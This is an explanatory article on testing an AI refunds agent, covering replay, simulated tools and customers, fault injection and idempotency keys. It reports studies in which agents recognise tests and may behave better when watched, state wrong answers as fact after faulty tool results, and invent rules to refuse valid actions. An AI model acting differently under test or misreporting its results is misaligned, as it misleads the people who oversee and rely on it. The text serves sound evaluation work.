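A candidate can score well by copying mistakes. If a member of staff wrongly refunded the full £80 for the sale coat, a candidate that gives this payment a high probability matches the record but is wrong. The tester can use the labels to solve this by rewarding a *low* probability for forbidden actions. The other agent's history can also influence the candidate, which reads it before acting. Gonuguntla notes that a model which takes over halfway picks up the earlier model's style from the text it reads. A refunds agent that reads six careful steps by an experienced member of staff may take a more careful seventh step than it would have taken on its own.

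Scoring against a single recorded action also penalises good alternatives. Suppose the record shows a delivery check, but looking up earlier refunds would have been just as good. One version of the agent checks delivery 20 per cent of the time and looks up earlier refunds the other 80 per cent. Another checks delivery 40 per cent of the time and otherwise pays at once, which is forbidden. The second version matches the record twice as often, although it makes a serious mistake 60 per cent of the time and the first makes none.

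Studies of agents that operate screens suggest that this happens in practice. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step agreement was a weak predictor of real task success during training, and they attribute this to checking against only one of several correct actions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate was 12 per cent on recorded paths and 36 per cent on live websites. *UItron* (2025) reports the same pattern and offers a further reason: a live agent can recover from an error, whereas one wrong step fails the recorded test. *OpenCUA*, whose recorded test accepts several valid actions per step, found that recorded and live scores rose together, at least for tasks limited to 15 steps.

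Step scores can also overrate the candidate, because they leave out what its own earlier mistakes would have led to. A replay that forces the candidate to follow the record has the same limitation.

Another drawback of published runs is that the candidate's model may have seen them in training, and could give the recorded action a high probability because it has memorized the text. The shop's own logs carry the same risk if anyone has used them to tune the agent. Recent private cases are the safest. To check older ones for memorization, the shop can change the names, dates and amounts, work out the new right answers and see whether the score falls.

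Cases missing from the recorded runs are the hardest errors to notice. The script never received complaints that the router sent elsewhere, and customers who knew that it refused partial refunds may have stopped asking for them. Once an agent that can discuss a torn lining takes over, those customers may come back. Some of the missing cases will be in the router's full log. To find the rest, somebody has to ask the staff what customers request by phone.

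### Recorded runs or simulated ones

Real cases contain problems nobody thought of. This is the best argument against testing the shop's agent only on invented customers in the sandbox, though doing so would avoid the difficulties above. By checking random conversations in this way, Williams and colleagues could have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Models can also recognise invented tests easily. When a GPT-5.2 detector judged whether transcripts came from tests, it flagged at least 98.9 per cent of those in each conventional evaluation as tests, but 5.1 per cent of those built on real conversations, close to the 5.4 per cent for real use. An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it will with customers.

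Gonuguntla provides the best opposing evidence. She stopped a coding agent partway through its task, let a different model continue, and compared the continuation with the recorded one. After an early switch, the new model reached the situations described in only 3 to 8 per cent of the remaining recorded steps. She also tried to predict which switched runs would succeed by looking up the new model's own logged run on the same task. This method missed all three successes and predicted two that never happened. The models were small and solved at most 3 per cent of the tasks, so these five wrong predictions are weak evidence about stronger agents. The early divergence is much better supported, with about 90 comparisons for each kind of switch.

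These results are compatible, because Williams and colleagues asked the new model for only one reply. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. Using the old model's conversations would not, on its own, have made any forecast for GPT-5.4 wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. It therefore seems reasonable to start a test from another agent's history, but not to keep following that history after the new agent has replied. The shop can take a real complaint at the point where a decision was due, let the refunds agent choose, and run the rest of the case in the sandbox.

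The shop can't learn much about very rare disasters from either source. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, and the shop has far fewer. It has to write test cases for those failures itself, starting with one in which a customer gets paid twice.

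## Simulated tests compared with live ones

Test cases written by the shop run in the sandbox, where almost everything the refunds agent interacts with is simulated. The payment tool is a dummy, a language model may play the customer, and a returned parcel can arrive in a second instead of two weeks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such environments, points out that a task can run without errors in a simulator whose tools or users behave differently from the real ones. How far the test results are off, and even in which direction, depends on what the tester has simulated.

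### Tools

The simplest substitute for a tool is a *stub*, a few lines of code that return a fixed reply such as "refund accepted" whatever the agent sends. A stub takes minutes to write, but it hides any fault that depends on earlier events. A working copy of the tool runs real logic on its own database, as the shop's dummy payment tool does with its ledger. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that reliable copies usually take a lot of manual work and that their quality is hard to check automatically.

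A language model can also simulate the tool. In *PhGPO* (2026), a study of how agents plan sequences of tool calls, the model reads the user's request, the recent calls, the tool's description and the new call's arguments, then writes a short reply in the tool's format. *Gecko* (2026) also gives the model the current state of the task, so later replies can stay consistent with earlier ones.

Language models often get that state wrong when a call changes it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the state of a system, one tool call and the tool's code, asked for the reply and the new state, and compared the answers with the results of running the code. The models got the state right 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it changed something. With a single change they were right 36 to 72 per cent of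 the time, and with five changes no model exceeded 4 per cent.

The models' replies were often correct even when the state was wrong. GLM-5, for example, matched the exact reply on 82 per cent of the state-changing calls but the exact state on only 21 per cent. A simulated payment tool with this weakness could confirm a £60 refund but leave the refundable balance at £60. If the agent then issued the refund again, the tool would accept it, and the ledger might not show the second refund.

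The scoring was strict, because one wrong timestamp failed the whole state and a model has no way to predict when the code will run. But among failures on calls with three or more changes, only about a quarter involved a timestamp or another value set at run time. Some failures came from invented rules. One model refused to mark a task as complete because it was "already completed", although the state it was given listed the task as in progress. In a payment system, the equivalent error would be refusing a valid refund by wrongly claiming that the customer had already received it.

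Liu and colleagues used synthetic systems as their reference, whereas *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated tools with real web services. Three agent models handled 158 requests in three settings: with the real services, with GPT-4o simulating them, and with a small model trained to simulate them on requests and responses from more than 7,000 services. The agents did significantly worse with GPT-4o than with the real services, but about as well with the trained model. A poor tool simulator can therefore make a sound agent look bad. The trained model's successful replies were much less accurate for services missing from its training data, and the comparison excluded requests for which a service was down.

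For a tool that pays out money, ordinary code is the better substitute, and the shop can check it against the real service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. For each one, the testers restored the state the real service had been in, sent the substitute the same call and compared the replies. The shop could do the same with 50 payment calls from the old script.

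Failed calls are worth including because simulators tend to return vague errors. The baseline in *MCP-Persona* returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. An agent that would stop after reading "order already refunded" may try again if it reads only "error".

### Data, time and load

Invented orders are too neat, and they contain complications in whatever proportions their writer chose. Masked copies of real orders do not change after the day they are copied, and they keep any bias in the recorded cases.

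A tester can simulate time by controlling the date that the agent and its tools read. The shop can set the date to 1 March, have a customer report a return, advance the date by 14 days and see whether the agent asks where the parcel is. This takes seconds, but nothing else changes unless somebody programs it to. If the courier's page still says "collected today", the agent faces a contradiction that no real customer would cause. A simulated month also doesn't produce the notes and habits that would accumulate over a real one. Reid and colleagues warn that short tests can miss behaviour that emerges only once agents start adapting to each other.

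Load is easier to generate in a simulated test. The shop can send a thousand complaints at once and replace the language model with a stub that takes as long to respond as the model usually does. This tests the shop's own database and message queue cheaply, but leaves out the model provider's slowdowns and its limits on calls per minute. Calling the real model includes them, but if the test shares an account with the live system, it can use up the limit and slow down the agents serving customers.

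### Simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, a standard test, with real people. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Normally, a language model plays the customer from written instructions, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

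The study recruited 451 people to play the customer. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer on those tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent of the time, though that 14-point inflation is the largest in the study and not typical. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower figures to trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

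The general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three.

Zhou and colleagues measured such differences in four areas: style, how much information customers give and when, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

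score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the rates are equal. Applied to the overall rates for GPT-4o, the formula gives:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Uncertain wording | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The User-Sim Index includes two more measures. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with people across five bands of task difficulty. The other measure compares the ratings that people and simulators gave after the conversations. The index is the mean of all six scores, with the calibration error reversed so that higher is better. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared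 with one another.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. A simulator can get the success rate roughly right while sounding unlike a person. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 found between groups of people. If the shop wants to estimate how often the agent will succeed, calibration error matters more than the overall index.

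The feedback also differed. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points.

The results of the automatic database check also differed from people's judgements. People considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33 per cent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Known faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring may explain part of the difference, but customers are also poor judges of some errors. Someone who gets £80 back for a £60 coat will probably call the conversation a success, so the shop needs to check the payment against its ledger as well as ask people to judge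 the conversation.

The human data also has weaknesses. The participants lived in the United States and were paid to play a part, and someone who is really owed £60 may be angrier than someone pretending to be. A language model also screened the conversations for quality. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a human had accepted, so the study may have lost some unusual but genuine behaviour.

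### Making simulated customers more difficult

Telling a simulator to be less helpful can make it less like a human user overall. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44 to 28 per cent, nearer the human figure of 11 per cent. But the share that were uncertain rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

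*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searches for better instructions automatically. A program writes several characters for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful older person, and simulated customers play them in conversations with an agent. A classifier then estimates how human each customer looks from 19 features of the messages, including their length and how often the customer pushes back. A second score measures how much of the range of real behaviour the characters cover. A language model edits the program using both scores, and the cycle repeats. The real behaviour for the shop and airline tasks came from the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected.

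On the shop tasks, the classifier's average probability that a simulated customer was human rose from 0.11 to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for real people. Human judges who did not know the source took the new simulated customers for people 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for real people and 46.5 per cent for the standard simulator. However, the score for reactions to errors on the airline and shop tasks together barely rose, from 54.4 to 54.8.

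The same paper also compares two versions of an agent, one trained on conversations with the standard simulator and the other on a mixture that included the new customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second version succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time and the first 29.5 per cent. The paper reports a 23 per cent improvement, which is relative; the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were independent and evenly split between the versions, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, so the raw difference could be due to chance. A comparison within tasks was more favourable to the second version, which had about twice the odds of success.

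For an admission test, the shop needs to know whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with real ones. Simulated customers can seem human and be useful for training even if the agent's success rate with them is different. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with the agents to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could pay a few dozen people to pose as customers in the sandbox, where payments are still simulated.

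### What live tests cost

A live test needs no simulated substitutes, but its mistakes may be permanent. *Gecko* has a model try its tool calls in simulation first, so that failed attempts have no side effects in the real system.

Live tests are also hard to repeat. After a failure, the order's balance has changed and the customer has gone. Outside services change or disappear too. Guo and colleagues had to write new requests for their comparison because many of the services behind their existing test set were no longer available.

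Live tests collect rare cases slowly. If the shop handles 2,000 refunds a week and gives the agent 2 per cent of them, the agent gets 40 a week. If one refund in a hundred is suspected fraud, collecting 300 such cases would take more than 14 years. The shop can write 300 cases for the sandbox in a few days, but they will contain only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought of.

A live test with real customers exposes them to the agent's mistakes. In the live chats of *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the two agents took unwanted actions in 18.6 and 10.2 per cent of conversations. No one lost anything because the participants were following invented scenarios, but a shop's customers would have had the wrong order cancelled or the wrong item returned.

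One compromise for tools is to connect the sandbox to a live service through a test account. Many payment companies offer a test mode that accepts real requests and returns real error codes without moving money. The shop has to allow one more network connection, and the test mode may still differ from the live one in speed, limits and fraud checks.

### When the agent recognises a test

The GPT-5.2 detector that Williams and colleagues used easily distinguished conventional tests from real use. Simulated customers are also easy to detect. The classifier in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* needed only 19 simple features to distinguish most of the standard simulators from people, and an agent reading the full messages has much more information than that.

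Both detectors had the single job of telling the two apart. An agent in the middle of a refund may never consider the question, or may act the same whatever the answer. These results therefore show that recognition is possible, not that it changes what an agent does. But if it does change behaviour, the effect on a test result can be large. Imagine that the refunds agent recognises 90 per cent of the test cases and fails on 0.1 per cent of those, but fails on 4.1 per cent of the cases it takes to be real. The test will show a failure rate of

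0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.1% = 0.5%

The agent would nearly always take real customers to be real, so the rate with them would be about 4 per cent, eight times the 0.5 per cent measured in the test. Adding more test cases of the same kind would only make the 0.5 per cent figure more precise.

The shop can at least remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested. For example, it can replace customer addresses at example.com with addresses at a spare domain it owns, which would be just as safe. It can also run the same complaints with and without such clues. If the agent fails more often without them, the original test result is too optimistic. Matching failure rates suggest that the result is accurate, but this evidence is weaker because both versions may share a clue that nobody noticed.

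Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests takes little effort and is worth doing. But Reid and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its action, so an agent that makes no such remarks may still have recognized the test.

### The safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for the gap between simulation and reality with a *safety factor*. If the agent fails at rate p in simulation, the operator plans for a live rate of p × n. With a simulated failure rate of 0.5 per cent and a factor of 4, the planning rate is

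0.5% × 4 = 2%

At 2,000 refunds a week, the shop should have enough staff and money to correct 40 failures, rather than the 10 expected from the simulated rate. If the shop's limit were 1 per cent, the agent would not yet qualify, even though its simulated failure rate is 0.5 per cent.

The factor of 4 is a judgement. Reid and colleagues advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting, but they give no formula. Calculating the factor would require the live failure rate, which the shop is trying to predict. Results from other systems provide a rough guide. In the τ-bench study, the agent failed 36.4 per cent of the time with people and 22.2 per cent with the most lenient simulator, a ratio of 1.6. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75. Neither figure is a good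 guide to rare payment errors, so it is reasonable to be cautious and choose 4. Once the agent has handled some real refunds, the shop can compare the simulated and live failure rates and choose a better factor for the next version.

The factor of four does not allow for chance in the simulated test. Two failures in 400 runs also come to 0.5 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the true simulated rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent, which would imply a live failure rate of about 6 per cent.

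When the simulation shows no failures, the factor doesn't help, because multiplying zero by it still gives zero. The shop could instead multiply an upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 1 per cent after 300 clean runs and gives a planning rate of 4 per cent. This covers only failures that the simulation can produce. If the dummy payment tool never times out, for example, the shop can't learn what the agent does after a time-out, however many clean runs it completes. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately disturbing the simulation to find rare failures, since repeating it under normal conditions may never produce them.

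### Choosing where to test

The shop can use the cheapest setting that contains whatever the answer depends on. Some questions need two.

| Question | Where to test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent calculate the right amount for thousands of different orders? | Simulation, with a working copy of the payment tool | Only complications that somebody included |
| Can it help a curt or confused customer? | Simulation, then paid people in the sandbox | People playing a part have no money at stake |
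| Does it pay twice after a time-out? | Simulation, with time-outs caused on purpose | Real time-outs may follow a different pattern |
| What would it decide on last month's complaints? | Replay | Recorded results may not apply once it departs from the record |
| Does a new prompt stop a known fault? | Replay | Similar faults may remain |
| Does the payment company accept its requests, and can it read the error codes? | Live service in a sandbox | Test mode may be faster or more lenient |
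| Can the system handle a busy Monday? | Simulation for the shop's own software, live model service for the provider's limits | May slow the live system if they share an account |
| Do customers accept its decisions, or learn to exploit them? | Real operation | Real people bear the mistakes |
| How often does it fail in ordinary work? | Real operation, with the planning rate as a guess beforehand | Slow to reveal rare failures |

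## Testing behaviour when tools and model calls fail

The shop uses *fault injection* to test the refunds agent, making a chosen call fail on purpose and watching what the agent does next. It does this because ordinary sandbox runs and replay can't be relied on to show what the agent does when a payment call gets no answer.

### From dependencies to a fault plan

The tester first lists the points where the agent depends on something outside itself. For the refunds agent, these are its calls to the model provider, its order lookups and its calls to the payment tool. Messages between agents can also get lost or go wrong, but testing for that requires the real peer agents.

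For each boundary, the plan lists the possible faults, how long each lasts and what the agent must do. The duration determines whether retrying makes sense. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transient faults, which soon clear by themselves; intermittent faults, which come and go; and permanent faults, which last until somebody repairs the cause. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave each retry of a temporary fault a 50 per cent chance of success, so two retries would get past three-quarters of such faults, but retrying after a permission error never worked.

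Like the other pass criteria, the required responses are fixed before the first run. The shop's plan might look like this:

| Boundary | Fault | How long it lasts | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Rate limit: the provider refuses further calls for now | Seconds to minutes | Wait and retry up to three times, then hand the case to staff |
| Model call | Malformed reply: a payment request breaks off halfway | One call | Ask the model once more, then hand over; never fill in a default |
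| Model call | Overlong context: the customer pastes in a year of emails | The whole case | Stop before the software drops earlier messages, and hand over |
| Order lookup | Time-out | One call to several hours | Retry twice, then tell the customer about the delay |
| Order lookup | No order under that number | Permanent | Ask the customer to check the number |
| Order lookup | Malformed result: the price field is empty | Until somebody repairs it | Hand over without guessing a price |
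| Order lookup | Plausible but wrong result: the £80 list price, not the £60 paid | Until somebody repairs it | Compare with the payment record, and hand over if they differ |
| Order lookup | Stale data: a copy from before yesterday's refund | Minutes to a day | Read the current balance from the payment tool before paying |
| Payment tool | Time-out, before or after the money moves | One call or a whole outage | Find out whether the payment exists before trying again |
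| Payment tool | Refusal: the customer's card account is closed | Permanent | Stop and hand over; never pay another card |

Writing the test plan can expose a gap in the system before any test runs. The agent can catch the wrong price only if it has a second source to compare it with. If it can't read the payment record, it will fail that test however careful it is, and the shop should fix the access instead of the prompt.

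Ordinary code can handle waiting and retrying after a failed call. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents' tool responses, then reran the agents with a response altered. For the weakest of their five agents, a retry mechanism raised the success rate after time-outs from as low as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. Retrying doesn't help with stale data, because the tool returns the same old value each time without an error. In those tests, the same agent succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whichever remedy the researchers tried.

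### One fault-injection run

Suppose a customer paid £60 for a coat, got £20 back last week for a torn lining, and has now returned the coat. The right refund is £40. The tester wants to know what happens if the lookup omits last week's refund.

1. **Matched run.** The tester runs the case without the fault, starting from a saved state, and the agent refunds £40. If it got the amount wrong here, a wrong amount under the fault would mean little.
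2. **Injection.** The tester restores the saved state and runs the case again. A small program between the agent and its tools lets each call through but deletes one line from the lookup's reply. It logs the change where the agent can't read it.
3. **Observation.** The tester reads the trajectory to see whether the agent received the altered reply, whether it remarked on anything odd, and what it did next.
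4. **Recovery.** All later calls work normally, so the agent can still ask the payment tool for the refundable balance and find that it is £40.
5. **Score.** The tester compares the payment ledger and the message to the customer with the required response.

If the agent asks for £60 and the shop's code blocks the payment, the tester should record that the safeguard worked and that the agent failed.

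As in replay, a single pair of runs is not enough to measure the effect of a fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports tests of six models on 24 tasks, in which two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. A run with a time-out matched a fault-free run 59.6 per cent of the time. Someone who compared each faulty run with one fault-free run might have blamed the time-out for a 40 per cent failure rate, when nearly all of those differences would have occurred without it.

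The tester also has to confirm that the fault happened and that it changed something. In 118 of the 2,100 runs that Kaynar and colleagues intended to disrupt, the agent never made the targeted call. Their partial-result fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the original result had only one row. Iannillo and colleagues found that 55 of their 450 runs were unaffected, and excluding these raised the measured loss of quality from 60 to 67 per cent. They also ran every task with the injector connected but inactive, and found that this had no significant effect on scores.

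### Failing safely and failing silently

In a plain success rate, a case handed to staff and a wrong payment count as the same result. The handed-over case takes a few minutes of staff time, while the wrong payment costs the shop money it may not get back. The test therefore needs to record at least three outcomes: the right result, a failure that the agent reports, and a wrong result that it presents as right.

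Kaynar and colleagues used these categories to score four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Across all faulty runs, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6 per cent, reported a failure in 37.1 per cent and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3 per cent. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Right answer | Reported failure | Wrong answer stated as fact |
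|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed result | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Time-out | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Permission errors stopped nearly every task, but the agents usually reported the failure. Partial results caused more hidden errors. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3 per cent figure is probably too low for data that really is incomplete, because it includes the runs in which the fault changed nothing.

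Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 per cent of runs where the call had worked. If this false-alarm rate is the same whatever the tool returns, the agents actually noticed only about 44 per cent of the wrong values.

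Telling an agent to be careful does little to help it handle faulty tool results. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction never to invent data reduced wrong answers from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, but did not reduce them when tools returned partial results. Kraishan asked two models to check every result briefly, and they noticed no more faults than before.

Checks in code helped more. Kaynar and colleagues combined them with a stronger model that watched the agent, and wrong answers fell to 10.8 per cent. When results were partial, wrong answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. The shop can detect missing entries by having the lookup return the number of past refunds along with the list. If the count is two and the list has one entry, a line of code can stop the case.

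An automated grader can score an agent higher for skipping a tool than for reporting that a tool is unavailable. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, one agent said it could not reach the map tool and offered another approach, and the grading model gave it zero on every measure. Another agent converted units from memory without calling any tool, and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A shop that used such scores to choose its refunds agent would favour one that guesses rather than one that hands cases over.

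Reporting a failure is not always safe either. After a payment time-out, the agent may honestly report that the refund did not go through when it did. A member of staff then pays the customer by hand, and the customer is refunded twice.

### The refund that was paid twice

The agent asks the payment tool to refund £20 for a torn lining. The payment company sends the money and records the refund, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. After 30 seconds, the agent's software reports a time-out. The agent would get the same time-out if the request had never arrived.

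If the agent tries again, the customer gets £40. If it assumes that the payment worked, the customer may get nothing. The shop's refund limit would not stop the second payment, because £40 is less than the £60 the customer paid. A rule against two refunds on one order would stop it, but would also block a second refund that the customer is owed, such as the balance when they return the coat.

An *idempotency key* solves this part of the problem. It is a label that the shop's software attaches to one intended refund:

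1. Before the first attempt, the software creates a key for this refund and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment company pays and stores the key with the result.
4. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company does not pay again.

Ordinary code should create one key for each refund decision and reuse it for every attempt. If the model made up a new key each time, the key would give no protection against paying twice. A key built from only the order number and the amount would also cause errors. Two separate £20 refunds on one order would share a key, so the customer would get only one of them. If the agent changed the amount to £19 on its second try, the key would change too, and a second payment would go through. Using one key per decision prevents both errors, provided the payment company rejects a repeated key that arrives with a different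 amount.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, used 96 saved model replies to test the software around a model, not the model's judgement. The replies added alerts, updated tickets or changed the status of a case. In one part of the experiment, Xu let each action take effect and then lost or delayed the target's reply. Three simple versions of the software each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, all changes of status, the target refused the second request because the status had already changed. The full version, which used keys and kept a lasting record of every action, repeated none.

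Xu then switched off *reconciliation*, the step in which the software queries the target to find out what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials the software could not tell whether the action had taken effect. With reconciliation on, it could tell in all 100. Similarly, if the shop had keys but no way to look up a payment, it would not pay twice, but it might not know what to tell the customer.

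This result is partly due to the design of Xu's software, which does not resend an unfinished action. If the payment company returns the original result for a repeated key, resending the action with the same key is a way to find out whether it went through. This works only while the company keeps a record of the key, and only if the shop's software still has the key after a crash.

The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, but even on the slower of the two test machines it handled three a second, enough to process the shop's 2,000 weekly refunds in about eleven minutes. A more serious drawback was that when Xu made the evidence log fail, the software left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark actions as finished without saved evidence. The study is a preprint by one author, who also built the software and the target and has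 not released the data. It reuses 24 cases thousands of times, so its clean results are weak evidence of how a real payment service would behave.

The shop should test a time-out before the money moves, one after it moves, and one after which the agent's software restarts before trying again. The agent passes only if the ledger shows exactly one payment and the customer receives an accurate message. If nobody can establish whether the payment exists, the agent should not pay again and should hand the case to staff with its key.

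### Why the studies disagree about damage

In published tests, the effect of faults on agents ranges from slight to severe. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two models and two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The full study has 1,280 runs and also varies the wording of requests. A program checks the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking. At the medium stress level, 17.5 per cent of tool calls go wrong. When Gupta tested fault types separately at that level, agents passed 98.75 per cent of runs with time-outs, 97.5 per cent with partial responses and 93.75 per cent with rate limits.

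Iannillo and colleagues found much larger drops in performance. They did 1,350 runs, testing 25 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks, three times under each of three conditions: without the fault injector, with it inactive, and with it injecting faults. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Most of the gap probably comes from how long the faults last. Many of Gupta's faults clear on a retry. In the other study, permanent faults made up 91.3 per cent of the weight in the fault mix. They affected every tool and usually began with the first call, so neither retrying nor switching tools helped. The fall to 3.23 therefore reflects how much the tasks needed working tools, as well as how the agents coped without them. Kraishan made one call fail, left later calls alone, and found that only the loss of a tool clearly changed how tasks ended.

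Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage because they reduced performance by 2.5 percentage points more than a mixture of faults did. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is two runs. Gupta also reports that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while an agent that critiques its own failures recovered from 35 of 52. Either difference could be due to chance.

**Model size.** Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of the same open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. When tools failed, the larger model did not retain more of its normal score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1 per cent of runs with faults, compared with 95.6 per cent for the smaller model, but about half of that gap was also present in runs without faults. Most of the unfinished runs hit the 50-minute limit. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage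 for either model, and a better model had few chances to recover because every tool was broken.

Kaynar and colleagues' tests of four agents give a different impression. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got 33.0 per cent of faulty runs right, and the 8-billion version got 18.9 per cent. But these figures are not adjusted for how well each model does with working tools, so the larger one may simply be better at the tasks. In Kraishan's study, models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary versions and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often.

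Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, but a higher score on ordinary refunds doesn't justify skipping the fault tests when the shop changes the model.

### Finding the fault from the logs

A tester who injects a fault knows what broke, but in live operation the shop would have only a wrong refund and a long log. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents *AgentChaosBench*, a benchmark that measures whether a language model can identify the fault from the log.

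Zhang and colleagues injected ten types of fault into five systems, each with three to five agents. They ran each pairing of system and fault on five inputs, which gave 250 faulty runs, and ran each system on its five inputs without a fault, for a total of 275 runs. They compared every faulty run with the clean run on the same input to check that the fault had left its expected trace. They then removed all signs of the injection from the logs and gave them to five models.

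The best model's first guess named the right type of fault in 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31 per cent of cases, and both in 22 per cent. Open errors were easy to identify, and every model listed a failed tool among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. When a safety check had wrongly let a request through, no model identified the fault in more than 1 of 25 cases.

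Giving a model the clean run for comparison helped it find some faults. One model with 14 billion parameters found 55 percentage points more of the overlong contexts and 35 points more of the slow tools. The comparison did not help with the bypassed safety check, because a false "pass" looks the same as a real one. The shop's log therefore needs to include the order facts that the reviewer saw, because a record of the approval alone doesn't show whether approving the refund was right.

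These results may understate what the shop could do, because Zhang and colleagues did not test using ordinary code to find the faults. One of their faults makes an agent repeat an identical tool call at least three times. The best model listed this fault among its top three guesses in only 12 of 25 cases, but a short program could count the repeats. The program would need to ignore harmless repeats, since one log contained 1,591 identical checks of a message queue. The shop can test its own logs by giving them to a colleague without the injector's record and asking what went wrong.

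### Choosing the faults and their rates

How often a tester should make calls fail depends on the purpose of the test. To check whether the agent responds correctly to a payment time-out, the tester should force a time-out in every run.

To estimate how many mistakes a fault will cause in live use, the shop has to multiply the agent's error rate in forced tests by the number of times the fault occurs live. Suppose time-outs affect one refund in 500, and the agent mishandles 5 of 50 forced time-outs. At 2,000 refunds a week, the shop expects four time-outs a week and a mistake in one-tenth of them, or about 20 wrong payments a year. The shop can do this calculation for each row of its plan and fix the most expensive faults first.

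Random faults can also reveal combinations of failures that nobody planned to test. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) mainly uses fault rates of up to 0.3 per tool step, with 0.4 and 0.5 as high-stress settings. It applies the same set of random seeds to every method it compares, so that they face matched conditions. If steps fail independently, a run of eight steps has a 57 per cent chance of at least one fault at a rate of 0.1 per step, and a 94 per cent chance at 0.3. Scores at such rates can show which of two agents copes better under stress, but they do not predict performance in normal operation.

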